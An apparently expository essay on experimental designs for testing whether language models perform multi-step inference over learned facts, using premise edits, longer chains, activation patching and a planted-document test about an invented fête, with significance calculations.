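If a model derives an answer from its premises, changing a premise should change the answer. Suppose a copy of the model learns from documents that consistently give 1990 as Taylor Swift's birth year. That year's literature laureate was Octavio Paz, who was born in Mexico City, so the answer to the three-hop question should change from Iria Flavia to Mexico City. A model that had memorised the old answer would keep it. A model that could combine only two of the facts might correctly switch from Cela to Paz but fail to give the new birthplace. Changing an irrelevant fact, such as Swift's height, should not affect the answer.

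This test is already familiar from attempts to correct facts in models by editing their weights. According to Yang and colleagues, if a model has learned a combined fact separately from its parts, editing one part won't update the combined fact. They cite Ju and colleagues (2024), who found that shortcuts between a question's subject and its answer can cause such failures.

An unchanged answer is therefore good evidence that the model stored the conclusion, as long as the edit changed the premise throughout the network. A network may hold several copies of a fact, and an edit may change only the one used to answer direct questions. The answer may also change without deduction, because documents written to teach the new premise may state what follows from it. This could have happened with the planted facts about baking. Experimenters would have to search those documents for the new conclusion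 too.

### Lengthening the chain

Longer questions usually involve more obscure facts, so a failure could come from either length or obscurity. A test can separate the two by keeping the last fact the same and starting further back. "Where was Camilo José Cela born?" takes one recall. "Where was the 1989 Nobel laureate in literature born?" takes two, and "Where was the Nobel laureate in literature from Taylor Swift's birth year born?" takes three. Each fact should also appear in each position across the set of questions, because a model may recall a fact from a name in the prompt but not from an intermediate result.

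If a model can chain facts in general, each extra step should lower accuracy by a similar proportion. If it can make only one or two combinations, accuracy should drop suddenly to chance when a chain needs more. If it relies on association, accuracy should depend on how closely the text connects the two ends of the chain, whatever its length.

The test needs a model that already does well on short chains. Yang and colleagues stopped at two hops because success was already so low that a third might have reduced it to nothing. Their best model combined two facts 8.4 per cent of the time. If adding a third fact were equally hard, it would get 0.7 per cent of three-hop questions right, which nobody could distinguish from guessing. Even steady success on long chains would not prove that a model took every step when it answered, because it may have already connected some of the facts during training.

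### Altering an intermediate result

Experimenters can test whether the network takes the steps while it answers by interfering with them. They run it on the question about Swift and, at the layer where it has worked out 1989, replace that internal state with the state for 1990 from another prompt. If the network is following the chain, it should now answer Mexico City. Reading 1989 from the internal state would be weaker evidence, because a network can represent a year without using it.

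A chain of three recalls needs two of these replacements, one for the year and one for the laureate. If the network has stored where each year's laureate was born, changing the year will change the answer even though the network never identifies the laureate. Experimenters should therefore also replace Cela with Paz in a later layer and leave the year alone. They can also check that replacing the year changes which laureate the network represents afterwards. If these tests all succeed, the second inference uses the result of the first.

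If the model reaches its answer by long deduction, each replacement should change the answer in the right way, whereas if it directly associates Swift with Iria Flavia, the answer should stay the same. The result may fall in between, because a network can follow the chain and use a shortcut at the same time. A replacement can also fail because the experimenters chose the wrong layer or copied only part of the state. The method is even harder to apply to a messy situation, because nobody knows in advance how a network would represent "the alibi covers the wrong hour".

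### A test about a messy situation

The four changes can be combined in a single test. Suppose that twenty stalls sold food at a fête in the invented village of Wexcombe, and some of the visitors fell ill. Four facts lead to a mechanic:

1. A local newspaper interviewed the visitors. Nearly everyone who fell ill had eaten at the pie stall, and hardly anyone else had.
2. A trade newsletter says that the pie stall bought its cream from Marsh Dairy.
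3. A delivery firm's report says that Marsh Dairy's cream travelled in a van the drivers call Juniper.
4. A garage's records say that Ines Calder last serviced Juniper's cooler.

Each fact is in a separate document. The first inference is that the bad food probably came from Marsh Dairy. This is an inference to the best explanation, since the visitors could have caught something from each other. The second inference goes from the dairy to the van, and the third from the van to Calder. Further documents link each of the other nineteen stalls to its own supplier, van and mechanic. All twenty mechanics therefore have the same kind of connection to the fête, and only the interviews point to Calder.

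The researchers write 400 such cases, each with its own invented names. They choose 200 at random to include all four facts. In the other 200, the controls, they replace one of the four facts with an irrelevant document of similar length. They state each fact in several wordings and scatter the documents through the pre-training text of a base model. Since developers often pack several short documents into one training sequence, the researchers keep documents from the same case in different sequences. They also check that the invented names don't occur in the rest of the text.

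After training, the model receives a sentence that could come from a news report: "Inspectors traced the illness at the Wexcombe fête to a faulty van cooler, last serviced by". Without letting the model write out any steps, the researchers compare the probabilities of the twenty mechanics' full names and count the answer as right if Calder's is the most probable. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* also compares the probabilities of answers directly, so that a model isn't marked wrong for failing to follow instructions.

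Three further checks make a failure easier to interpret. The first is whether the model can recall each of the four facts when asked directly. The second is whether it can answer shorter versions of the question that start from Marsh Dairy, which takes one inference, or from the pie stall, which takes two. The third is whether it can follow the story at all when it has the documents in the prompt and can write out its reasoning.

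### What the scores would mean

A model that guesses has a 5 per cent chance of being right on each question, so it will get an average of 200 × 0.05 = 10 right. The standard deviation is

√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1.

Guessing gives 16 or more right answers in about 4.4 per cent of tests, and 20 or more in about 0.27 per cent, or one in 375. Twenty is therefore a reasonable threshold, but only if the researchers choose the snapshot and the wording of the question beforehand. If they ran 557 independent tests, one for each of OLMo 7B's snapshots, they could expect one or two scores of 20 or more from guessing alone.

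These figures also assume that the questions are independent, so each case needs its own suppliers, vans and mechanics. If ten fêtes shared Marsh Dairy and Juniper, one lucky association between the dairy and Calder could produce ten right answers.

If each of the three inferences succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, and the model guesses whenever one fails, the expected score is 200 × (q³ + 0.05(1 − q³)):

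| Success rate of each inference | Expected right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 30% | 15 |
| 50% | 34 |
| 60% | 51 |
| 90% | 149 |

A score of about 50 with all four facts and about 10 in the control would be strong evidence for multi-step inference. Association could not easily explain the difference, because the control cases have the same kinds of names and documents. The evidence would be stronger if a second copy of the model, trained on interviews that blamed the fish stall, named the fish stall's mechanic instead. A score just above 20 would show only that the model sometimes makes three inferences in a row, not that it does so routinely when it predicts ordinary text.

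A score near 10 would support the view that base models make only short inferences, provided the model recalled the facts and did well on the one-inference version. It would almost rule out a success rate of 60 per cent per inference. If the model scored as high on the control as on the complete cases, and both scores were well above 10, it would be using a leak or a shortcut, and the test would have to start again with new documents.

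Some results would be inconclusive. A model with a 30 per cent success rate would score 15 on average, but guessing would score at least 15 about 8 per cent of the time. With 800 questions, the same model would get about 60 right, compared with 40 for guessing, a difference of more than three standard deviations. A score of 22 would be weak evidence if the control scored 16, because the difference between two sets of 200 pure guesses has a standard deviation of about 4.4.

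If the test is inconclusive, the most likely reason is that the model fails even with one inference, since models combine invented facts much less often than natural ones. The researchers would then have to repeat the test with natural facts, searching a fully public training dataset for cases where all the premises are common but the conclusion is never stated.

If the model succeeded, the researchers could learn more about when it made the inferences by leaving the garage's records out of training and putting them in the prompt, with all twenty vans and mechanics listed. The model could not then have learned during training that Calder was the answer. To choose her, it would have to connect the fête to Juniper using what it had learned, and find Juniper in the list while answering.
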